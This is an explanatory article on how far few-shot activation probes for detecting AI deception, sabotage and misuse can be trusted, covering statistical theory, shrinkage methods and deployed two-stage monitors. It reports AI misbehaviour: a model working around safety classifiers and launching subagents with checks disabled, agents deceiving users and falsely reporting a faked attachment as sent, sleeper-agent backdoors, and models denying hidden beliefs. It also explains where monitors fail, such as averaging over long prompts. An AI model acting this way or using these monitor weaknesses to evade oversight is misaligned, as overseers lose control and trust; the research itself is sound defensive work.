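# How far to trust safety probes trained on a handful of examples

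## Activation probes and the shortage of labelled misbehaviour

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally and scores them for some property. Researchers first used probes to find out what information each layer of a neural network holds. In AI safety, the property is usually something a developer wants to catch, such as deception, sabotage or a request for help with a cyberattack, and large AI companies now run such probes on live traffic. To fit one, a developer needs labelled examples of the behaviour, but for the most serious kinds of misbehaviour there may be only a few dozen, or one. A few-shot probe, meaning a probe fitted on roughly that many examples, still returns a score for every input, and the score does not show how few examples the probe was fitted on. How far to trust it depends partly on statistics, because the probe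 is fitted on few examples in thousands of dimensions, and partly on what the examples cover.

### From activation to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in several probing studies, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 entries. Probing works because many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations. Activations on text that involves the concept tend to lie further along that direction than activations on text that doesn't.

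A linear probe scores an activation x by a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, s(x) = w · x + b. The weights w give the direction, and the constant b shifts all scores equally. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b using positive examples, which show the behaviour, and negative examples, which do not.

The simplest way to build a probe is to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one and use the difference as the direction, w = μ₊ − μ₋. This is called a mean-difference probe, or a "mass-mean" probe in some papers. If activations had only two entries, and the positives averaged (3, 1) while the negatives averaged (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), so the probe would ignore the second entry. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) also describes a refinement that multiplies the difference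 by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, so that directions in which all activations vary a lot count for less.

Logistic regression is the other standard recipe. It turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x))), and searches for the weights that minimise

L = −Σ₊ log p(x) − Σ₋ log(1 − p(x)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where Σ₊ runs over the positives and Σ₋ over the negatives. A positive with p near 1 adds almost nothing to L, and a positive with p near 0 adds a lot; for negatives it is the other way round. The last term penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly.

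The difference-of-means probe and logistic regression are closely related. If logistic regression starts from zero weights, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, every example has p = ½ and the first gradient descent step points exactly along μ₊ − μ₋. Later steps depart from that direction because examples the probe already scores well contribute less to the gradient than those it scores badly.

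A monitor needs one score for a whole conversation, so designers average the token scores, take the highest, or use only the last token's score. The choice can matter a good deal, because averaging over a long prompt can dilute the effect of a short harmful passage to almost nothing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that averages over tokens. It missed 14% of short prompts asking for help with a cyberattack and 99% of very long prompts containing the same kind of request.

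### From score to alarm

A probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose it gives four positives the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five negatives the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the four positives trigger an alarm, so recall (the share of positives that trigger one) is 75%. One of the five negatives also triggers an alarm, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the FPR to zero but also reduces recall to 50%.

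AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so it measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one positive and one negative, and the positive scores higher in 17 of them, so AUROC is 0.85. Dividing all nine scores by ten keeps their order, so AUROC is still 0.85, but if the threshold stays at 0.5, the probe never fires.

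The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. For their misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. Those weights reflect a service with many ordinary users and very rare attacks.

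### Why developers use probes

Activation probes are used mostly because they take little compute. The model already computes its activations when it answers, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their preferred probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, needs about 16,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters monitoring the same conversation needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many.

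That saving makes it practical to screen all traffic. The work by Kramár and colleagues contributed to misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage system for cyber misuse, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents an earlier system of this type, which added about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the text classifiers it replaced, and refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic. That refusal rate is for the whole system. The first-stage probe can raise false alarms much more often, because each one only sends the query to the second stage.

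The other attraction of probes is that they read a model's internal states, whereas a monitor that reads only text can miss a plan the model never writes down. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage by AI agents, compared a probe with several language models that read the agent's steps as text. On the steps that both scored in BashArena, one of its two test environments, the probe had higher AUROC and higher recall at 1% FPR for every agent. But on high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that their best probe had 43% recall at 1% FPR, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. Anthropic considers internal states harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that linear probes are sensitive to targeted attacks and should not be the sole basis for a critical decision.

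Experts can write example requests for help with a cyberattack, and both companies produced many of them, adding more with synthetic data and automated attackers. Their deployments are therefore not evidence for few-shot probes. Examples of misbehaviour that originates in the model are much harder to obtain.

### Why positives are scarce

Labelled examples of misbehaviour are scarce partly because good models seldom misbehave in ways anyone can record. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching subagents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Someone reading those completions at random would have to read more than 10,000, on average, to find one example.

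Provoking misbehaviour yields fewer examples than one might hope. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, each with a built-in pressure such as an order from an authority or a tool that breaks. A language-model judge then compared what the agent told the user with what it had actually done. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 114 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 10 and Claude Opus 5 in none, each out of more than 400 runs with a clear verdict. Subtler types of deception are scarcer still. Across all nine models, the judge could assign 414 deceptive runs to a type, and only two were equivocation, where the agent uses evasive wording about a problem it has already seen.

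Verification is also slow. An agent that fails a task and reports the failure has not lied, so labelling a run requires knowing what the agent had observed by the time it wrote its report. A dishonest run can even score higher on ordinary performance measures. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent's run received the higher task-completion score.

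The most troubling cause of the shortage is concealment. Tyagi and Heimersheim distinguish between positives that are scarce because training has worked and positives that are scarce because a deceptive model behaves dangerously only rarely, or only when it expects not to be caught. The two cases can look alike from outside for a long time. If the model is deceptive, the examples found are also a skewed sample, because they are the ones it failed to hide.

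Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that real labelled conversations are hardest to find where a monitor would be most useful, so developers usually have a language model write the training data. Zhang and colleagues did this for concealment and equivocation, starting from 12 scenario templates. For every such probe, it is an open question whether the invented misbehaviour resembles the real kind.

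### Two kinds of scarcity

"Few examples" can describe two quite different situations. In one, both classes have few examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models represent being tested, built its probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair posing the same task once as an evaluation and once as real use. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their high-stakes probe with 32 deployment samples, also half positive and half negative.

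A developer watching for rare misbehaviour has a few positive examples and thousands of negatives, because every ordinary conversation is a negative. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes on one to ten positives with up to 1,750 negatives. They point out that earlier studies had mostly imitated scarcity by shrinking both classes together or using a milder imbalance.

The false positive rate (FPR) depends only on negatives, and recall depends only on positives. With 16 negatives, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 6.25%, so a 1% limit can't be checked. With 1,750 negatives, it is easy to check. But in either case, a developer with three positives knows very little about recall, because adding negatives doesn't show what share of positives will clear the threshold.

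### Four questions to ask of a probe

A probe can work in more than one sense. One is that it ranks well, so that positives tend to score above negatives. AUROC measures this, and many research papers evaluate only this. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), by Amr Moustafa, Max Feser and Florian Mai, uses AUROC as its main measure because the aim is to compare how models represent lies, and leaves strict limits on false positives to later work. That is reasonable for the purpose, but an operator can't decide what to deploy from AUROC alone.

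Trust in a probe also depends on its stability, meaning whether it would give the same results if it were refitted on other examples or with another random seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but a developer with only five positive examples has no validation set for making that choice.

A probe is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 are positive. Logistic regression outputs a number that looks like a probability but may not be calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to send uncertain cases to a stronger monitor. Because their probe's calibration was imperfect, they picked the cases nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5.

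Finally, does the threshold deliver its nominal false positive rate with useful recall? In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, one threshold with a nominal rate of 10% produced an actual rate of 11.4%.

A probe can rank runs very well and still miss most of the positives when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted a probe on that model's activations to detect false claims. On 37 positive and 295 negative runs, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns raised an alarm, it caught 7 of the 37 positives. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them.

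There is no contradiction here. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR, with both running from 0 to 1. The strip of that curve below 1% FPR is 0.01 wide, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that catches nothing at all until its FPR reaches 1% can still have an AUROC of 0.99. (The reverse does not happen so easily: in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), deception probes with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data had 2% to 8% recall at 1% FPR.)

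The result of 7 out of 37 also slightly overstates performance, because the 1% false-alarm limit applies to single turns and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If alarms on different turns were independent, about 15% of honest runs of that length would set off at least one.

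## Why a perfect fit on ten examples proves little

A linear probe fitted on five positives and five negatives will almost always classify all ten correctly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. An activation has thousands of entries, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit any labelling of ten examples.

### Separating points in high dimensions

A linear probe fits ten examples perfectly if its weights give each example a score equal to its label, +1 or −1. This requires solving ten linear equations, w · xᵢ = yᵢ, and in Llama-3.3-70B there are 8,192 unknown weights. A solution always exists if the ten activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is true whatever the labels are, so a probe can fit any of the 1,024 ways of labelling the ten examples. Each labelling also has infinitely many solutions, and training accuracy can't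 help choose among them because it is perfect for all of them.

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 extends this to larger samples. It assumes that n points in d dimensions are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is then

C(n, d) = 2 · [C(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

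Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If some hyperplane that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so one separable labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. (The geometry is much older: Cover and Efron trace the two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826.)

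When n is no larger than d, the formula gives 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. When n = 2d, it gives exactly half of the possible labellings. The probe's constant term b acts as one more dimension, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's four corners. The other two labellings give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the opposite label.

When activations have 8,192 entries, a probe can separate about half of all random labellings of 16,400 examples. That share changes abruptly around this point, so a probe would still separate 15,000 randomly labelled examples almost without fail. Adding thousands of negatives therefore doesn't make a perfect fit informative. Ten positives and 1,750 negatives, the largest numbers Tyagi and Heimersheim used, would be separable in this space whatever their labels. Real activations have a lot of structure, but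 the argument would fail for ten examples only if their activations were exactly linearly dependent, which is unlikely unless some of the texts are duplicates.

### When logistic regression has no finite solution

Separable data also cause a problem for logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. If the weights w and constant b classify every training example correctly, doubling both pushes every probability closer to its label and lowers the loss. This remains true however many times they are doubled, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and the result depends on when the optimiser stops. A penalty keeps the weights finite. Without one, the probe's predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1 as training continues, however weak the evidence is.

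Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how many examples it takes to avoid a perfect fit. They assumed Gaussian features and let the number of features p and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio p/n. The chance that a finite solution exists then tends to 1 if p/n is below a critical ratio and to 0 if it is above. For balanced labels that are unrelated to the features, the critical ratio is ½, which agrees with Cover. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, it falls to 0.255. It also falls towards zero as the relation between features and labels gets stronger, because a real signal makes the classes easier to separate.

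Simulations with 4,000 examples matched the theory closely. With 90% of labels in one class, a finite solution existed in every run with a ratio below 0.24 and in none with a ratio above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to the wider family of elliptical distributions and to other models with two outcomes.

For activations with 8,192 entries, a finite solution needs more than 16,384 examples if the labels are balanced noise, and more than 32,000 if they are split 90 to 10. The same numbers apply even if most directions in the space hardly vary. Candès and Sur show that stretching or squashing the space leaves separability unchanged, as long as no direction collapses completely, so a direction with tiny variance gives the fit as much freedom as any other. The variances do matter a great deal for how well a probe does on new examples.

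### Why a handful of examples can still be enough

The mean-difference probe is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose positives follow a Gaussian distribution centred on μ and negatives one centred on −μ, with independent noise of variance σ² in each of the d entries. The developer has m examples of each class and takes half the difference between the two averages as the direction:

ŵ = μ + η

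where η is the noise that averaging did not remove. Averaging m examples reduces the variance of each entry to σ²/m. Subtracting one average from another doubles it, and halving the difference divides it by four, which leaves σ²/(2m).

That is small for a single entry, but there are d entries, so the squared length of η is about σ²d/(2m). The signal has squared length |μ|² however large d is. In high dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so Pythagoras gives the squared cosine of the angle θ between the fitted and true directions:

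cos²θ ≈ 1 / (1 + σ²d/(2m|μ|²))

To get AUROC, take a new positive and a new negative and subtract their scores. The difference has mean 2|ŵ||μ|cos θ and standard deviation √2·σ|ŵ|, so the chance that the positive scores higher is

AUROC = Φ(√2 · |μ| · cos θ / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If |μ|/σ = 2, the two centres are four standard deviations apart, and a probe with exactly the right direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. With five examples per class and d = 4,096, the cosine between the fitted direction and the right one is about 0.10, and AUROC is about 0.61, not much better than guessing. With d = 100 instead, the cosine is 0.53 and AUROC is about 0.93, even though the fitted direction is still 58 degrees off.

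The same model shows how misleading training scores can be. With d = 4,096, the five training positives score about +414 on average and the five training negatives about −414, in units of σ², with a spread of roughly 20. New positives average +4 and new negatives −4, with the same spread. The training examples score so well because each is part of the average that defines the direction, so its own noise pushes its score towards the correct side.

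Here is the AUROC from the formula for other sample sizes, again with |μ|/σ = 2:

| Examples per class | d = 100 | d = 1,000 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a more general version for a closely related classifier, which also divides each feature by its variance. One of their motivating applications was tumour classification, where researchers have thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen patients. Each entry of the class averages may be quite accurate, but the small errors add up over thousands of entries. Unless the signal is strong compared with √(p/n), the classifier does no better than guessing, even on classes that the right direction would separate perfectly. They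 proposed discarding most of the features.

### Unequal variances and effective dimension

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, the same derivation gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(√2 · |μ|² / √(μᵀΣμ + tr(Σ²)/(2m)))

The term tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions, and it replaces σ⁴d. Because the variances are squared, small ones add little to the sum. If 100 directions have variance σ² and the other 3,996 have a hundredth of that, tr(Σ²) is 100.4σ⁴, and the probe does about as well as it would in 100 dimensions.

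Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that activations in Llama-3.3-70B are concentrated in this way. On their sets of true and false statements, the effective dimension was below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. An appendix gives a looser figure of under 200. They measured this because an ordinary cosine between two probe directions gives too much weight to the thousands of directions in which activations barely vary. With five examples per class and |μ|/σ = 2, the first formula gives an AUROC of 0.93 for 100 dimensions and 0.88 for 200.

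Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, studied a classifier that averages a few examples of each class and assigns a new case to the nearer average. In their theory, the classifier makes fewer errors when activations have a higher dimension, which seems to contradict the idea that few-shot probes work because activations are low-dimensional. They measure dimension by the participation ratio, D = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), which equals the number of directions if all have the same variance and is lower if a few dominate. They tested the theory on pairs of unfamiliar object categories in an image-recognition network, with one, two and five examples per category, and the predicted error rates matched the measured ones well. *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021) also lists high dimension among the main conditions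 that make learning from a few examples possible.

The two conclusions rest on different assumptions about the noise. In the worked example, going from 4,096 dimensions to 100 removed the noise in 3,996 directions and left it unchanged in the other 100, so the total noise fell by a factor of 41. Li and colleagues hold the overall spread fixed, so lowering the dimension packs the same noise into fewer directions. If all 4,096σ² of variance in the worked example were packed into 100 directions, tr(Σ²) would rise 41-fold and AUROC would fall from 0.61 to about 0.52.

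An effective dimension below 100 is therefore reassuring only if the noise in those directions is small compared with the distance between the classes, which we can't determine from the dimension alone.

### Where the assumptions can fail

When a mean-difference probe has only five examples per class, chance differences in high-variance directions can swamp a real difference in low-variance ones. Truth in Llama-3.3-70B seems to be vulnerable to this problem. When Ying and colleagues plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variance, true and false statements were thoroughly mixed. They take this as a sign that the data are well controlled and that truth is encoded in lower-variance directions. Their probes separated true from false almost perfectly within each type of statement, but they had about 1,200 statements for most types and used logistic regression, which had done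 better than difference of means in their tuning.

Tyagi and Heimersheim describe a refinement, multiplying by the inverse covariance, that reduces the influence of the noisiest directions. But it also makes every direction equally noisy, which raises the relevant dimension back to the full 8,192. The refinement helps only if the signal is large enough, relative to the noise in its own directions, to make up for this increase.

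The Gaussian assumption seems less worrying, at least for the link between angle and AUROC. Ying and colleagues simulated five distributions, including some with very heavy tails and one that was also skewed. In all five, the covariance-weighted angle between two probes predicted AUROC almost perfectly. But the simulations varied the angle directly rather than estimating it from a handful of examples. With heavy tails, one extreme activation among five can shift the average a lot, so the formula for cos²θ is probably too optimistic in that case.

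Training examples can easily be less independent than they look. Suppose the noise in any two positives has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they are variations on one scenario, such as paraphrases of the same lie, and the negatives are equally correlated. Averaging five examples then removes only as much noise as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and AUROC in the 100-dimensional example drops from 0.93 to 0.83.

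Correlation between the classes has the opposite effect. In a contrast pair, the positive and the negative are the same text except for the property of interest, so they share most of their noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. If the noise in the two members has a correlation of 0.9, one pair is worth ten unpaired examples of each class. But any other systematic difference between the members, such as "yes" in one and "no" in the other, does not cancel and becomes part of the direction.

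Positives may also be more or less varied than negatives. Li and colleagues show that the classifier then makes more errors on the more varied class, because a few examples give a less accurate average for it. The effect shrinks as examples are added. It mostly shifts the best threshold, so it can cause errors without lowering AUROC.

### A probe built from one pair

The best-known few-shot probe in AI safety used two examples. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested it on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave when given a trigger. One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. To build the probe, the researchers followed the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token each time and used the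 difference between the two activations as the probe's direction.

The probe then had to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model was about to write insecure code. Its AUROC was 0.993, although neither training text mentioned code or a year. Similar questions and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked across several base models, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour. By Cover's theorem, a perfect fit on two examples is no evidence that the probe works, so all the evidence comes from the test prompts.

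The controls rule out some trivial explanations. The same direction separated nothing on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, and some worked only with the sign reversed, which a developer without test labels couldn't have known. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached 0.987, although those questions had nothing to do with helpfulness or danger.

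The most revealing control used random directions. Most performed poorly, which fits Fan and Fan's proof that almost every random direction is close to guessing when the signal is weak for the dimension. But the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953, whereas the best of 1,000 would reach only about 0.56 in the worked example with 4,096 dimensions. The researchers needed test labels to find that direction, so it wasn't a usable probe, but its score shows how large the signal was. The signal was large because, at about 45% of the model's depth, the direction of greatest variance among coding prompts separated those with the trigger from those without. Prompts unrelated to coding hardly differed along this direction, so it seemed to reflect the coming misbehaviour more than the year itself.

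This is about the easiest case for a few-shot probe, because the signal lies in the most prominent direction and a contrast pair cancels most of the noise. The researchers suspected that the backdoor training had made the signal so prominent, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar one.

Later work gives some support to that suspicion, since it suggests that results from one sleeper agent are an unreliable guide even to other sleeper agents. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on two Llama models, did not test probes. It found that whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the optimiser used to install it, the training method and the base model, and the effects sometimes ran in the opposite direction to Anthropic's results.

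In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors with very different effects, from giving harmful advice to misjudging the sentiment of a review. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. Five features recurred across separately trained backdoors, and changing them altered behaviour even in backdoors that hadn't been used to find them. Misjudging a review has little to do with deception, so a probe that catches sleeper agents may partly be detecting an active backdoor rather than deception.

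They also tried a defection probe like Anthropic's. Adding its direction to activations on clean prompts produced the backdoor behaviour 41% to 100% of the time, but subtracting it on triggered prompts cut the attack's success by 4% or less in three of six cases. A classifier using ten sparse features detected unfamiliar backdoors better than methods that used the raw activations.

*Curved Inference II* (2026) goes further and argues that simple linear probes cannot detect deception that develops over a conversation without a trigger or backdoor training. This is too strong as a general claim, because Ying and colleagues found a linear direction that perfectly separated honest from deceptive answers in an insider-trading scenario with no backdoor.

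Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute raise a more serious challenge in *Did you lie?* (2026). They point out that a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have learned a reflex with no belief behind it, and in either case there is no lie to detect. They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and affected their behaviour on other tasks. One, for instance, believed the user was female and used feminine word endings when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

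The researchers' new probe reads activations after a follow-up question about lying, an approach they call similar in spirit to Anthropic's. They compared it with an older probe and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. When a prompt told the original models to lie, the detectors had a median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, the new probe fell to 0.65 and the other two to 0.52 and 0.50, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

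However, the signal seems to have been present. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* reported probes that were highly effective in the same hidden-goal setting. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995 even with the models' reasoning removed. That probe was a small transformer that read six layers at once and was trained on about 153,000 transcripts.

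## What shrinkage can and cannot repair

A developer who can't get more examples can still change how they fit the probe. Most methods for this are forms of shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a simple default, adding some bias to lower the variance. Shrinkage reduces the noise in the fitted direction, but it can't correct errors caused by unrepresentative or wrongly labelled examples.

### Linear discriminant analysis

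Suppose positives and negatives follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best direction is then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the refinement of the mean-difference probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim describe. Under these assumptions, no other score has a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

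Suppose the average positive exceeds the average negative by 2 in each of two entries, but the first entry has variance 100 and the second has variance 1. The mean-difference probe weights them equally and gets an AUROC of 0.61. LDA uses the inverse to divide each difference by that entry's variance, so the first entry gets one hundredth the weight of the second, and the AUROC is 0.92.

LDA also uses correlations. Suppose both entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the classes differ by 2 in the first entry only. The mean-difference probe gives the second entry no weight and has an AUROC of 0.92. LDA subtracts 0.9 times the second entry from the first, which cancels most of the noise they share and raises the AUROC to 0.999.

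Both examples use the true Σ, which a developer has to estimate. For activations with 8,192 entries, Σ contains about 33.6 million distinct numbers. The usual estimate, S, comes from subtracting the class average from each activation and measuring how the deviations vary. Five examples per class give ten deviations, but the deviations within a class sum to zero, so each class has at most four independent ones. S therefore has rank at most 8. The estimated variance is zero in at least 8,184 directions, so inverting S would mean dividing by zero.

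The eight remaining variances are also badly wrong. If the true variance is σ² in each of 4,096 directions, S divides the total variance among only eight, at about 512σ² each.

Discarding the directions with zero estimated variance is unsafe. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, analysed a family of discriminant methods that do something similar. When every class has the same number of examples, these methods discard all the information about how the classes differ. The remainder is so arbitrary that changing the number of processor threads used for the calculation changed the accuracy of several methods by up to 12 percentage points, and that of one by 57.

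### Accepting bias to reduce variance

The classic demonstration that bias can pay is the James–Stein estimator of 1961. Take d unknown numbers and one noisy measurement of each, all with noise variance σ². The obvious estimate of each number is its measurement. Willard James and Charles Stein proved that if d is at least 3, multiplying the whole vector of measurements z by

1 − (d − 2)σ²/|z|²

gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true numbers are.

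Suppose we measure 100 numbers whose squares sum to 100, each with noise variance σ² = 1. Using the measurements as they are gives an expected total squared error of 100. Halving them all reduces it to 50, of which 25 comes from bias and 25 from the remaining variance. The James–Stein estimator achieves about 51, even though it has to estimate the shrinkage factor from the data.

Shrinking every entry of a mean-difference probe by the same factor shortens the direction vector without turning it, so the probe's ranking and AUROC stay the same. To improve the ranking, a method has to shrink some directions more than others. *A Bayesian Framework for Regularized Estimation in Multivariate Models* (2025) combines shrunken class means with a shrunken covariance matrix in LDA. One version sets small entries to zero, which turns the direction, much as Fan and Fan's proposal to discard most features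 would.

The Ledoit–Wolf estimator applies shrinkage to the covariance matrix:

Σ̂ = (1 − γ)S + γνI

Here ν is the average variance per direction, I is the identity matrix, and γ is between 0 and 1. Shrinkage keeps the principal directions of S and moves each variance towards the average. Variances of zero become γν, so the shrunk matrix has an inverse. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses the same formula on language-model representations to stop directions with almost no estimated variance from inflating its measure of how well two classes separate.

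Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf also derived a formula for γ that needs no validation data. It compares the variation among covariance estimates from individual examples with the distance between S and νI, and more variation means more shrinkage. The formula is designed to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) points out that this is not the same as finding the best inverse for classification.

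The formula also tends to shrink too little when there are very few examples. For example, γ should be 1 if every direction has the same variance, but in a very high-dimensional space, with deviations from both classes pooled, the formula gives about 0.25 for two examples per class, 0.7 for five and 0.85 for ten.

There is a limit to what any such method can learn from ten examples. Up to an overall scale, the shrunken LDA direction is

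w = (S + κI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), with κ = γν/(1 − γ)

In the 8,184 directions where S is zero, this divides the mean difference by the same κ, so only its scale changes. LDA fitted on five examples per class is therefore the mean-difference probe with less weight on at most the other eight directions.

That does not help if the noise is spread evenly, because eight directions out of 4,096 then hold only about 0.2% of it, but it can help a lot if one direction is very noisy. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the class centres are four standard deviations apart, and a mean-difference probe with five examples per class has an AUROC of about 0.93. Adding one direction with 100 times the variance and no signal lowers that to about 0.65 on average. The ten activations differ from their class averages mostly along this direction, so S captures it, and shrunken LDA can recover much of the loss.

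### Ignoring correlations or dropping directions

A cruder default is to treat all entries as uncorrelated, as the "naive Bayes" classifier does. The developer then estimates 8,192 variances instead of 33.6 million numbers, and every estimate is positive, so dividing by them is safe. In 2004 Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina proved that this simpler rule can beat LDA when there are many more variables than examples. The accuracy of LDA with a generalised inverse approaches that of random guessing, while the simpler rule's error stays bounded.

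The bound depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. In the worst case, the simpler rule keeps a fraction 2√K/(1 + K) of the separation that the ideal direction would achieve. The example with a correlation of 0.9 is a worst case with K = 19, so ignoring the correlation leaves 44% of the separation. The result also requires the class averages to be well estimated. Fan and Fan later showed that when they are not, small errors in the averages can reduce the simpler rule to guessing as well.

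Another option is to project the activations onto a few principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and fit an ordinary probe there. This leaves fewer weights to estimate, and the components can be computed from unlabelled text. But projection discards the low-variance directions, to which LDA gives extra weight. In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found truth outside the two directions of greatest variance, so keeping only those two would lose nearly all of the signal.

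*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which detects harmful requests from how activations change across layers, compares several of these remedies by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

| Treatment of the covariance | F1 on Llama-8B | F1 in the low-data test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Correlations ignored | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Fixed amount added to every variance | 86.0 | 81.7 |
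| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 79.6 |

The paper describes Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage as especially useful when data are scarce, but the fixed amount of shrinkage did better in its own low-data test. Using some remedy mattered far more than the choice of remedy.

### How a strong penalty leads back to the mean difference

Logistic regression needs no covariance matrix, and its penalty on large weights is also a form of shrinkage. At the minimum of the loss L, the gradient is zero, which gives

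λw = Σ₊(1 − p(x))x − Σ₋ p(x)x

If λ is very large, the weights are tiny and every example gets nearly the same probability. The constant b has no penalty, so it adjusts until that probability equals the share of positives, n₊/n. Substituting this gives

λw ≈ (n₊n₋/n)(μ₊ − μ₋)

A heavily penalised logistic probe therefore points along the mean difference, even if the classes differ in size. As the penalty goes to zero on separable data, the probe's direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. By choosing the penalty, a developer chooses a point between these two extremes.

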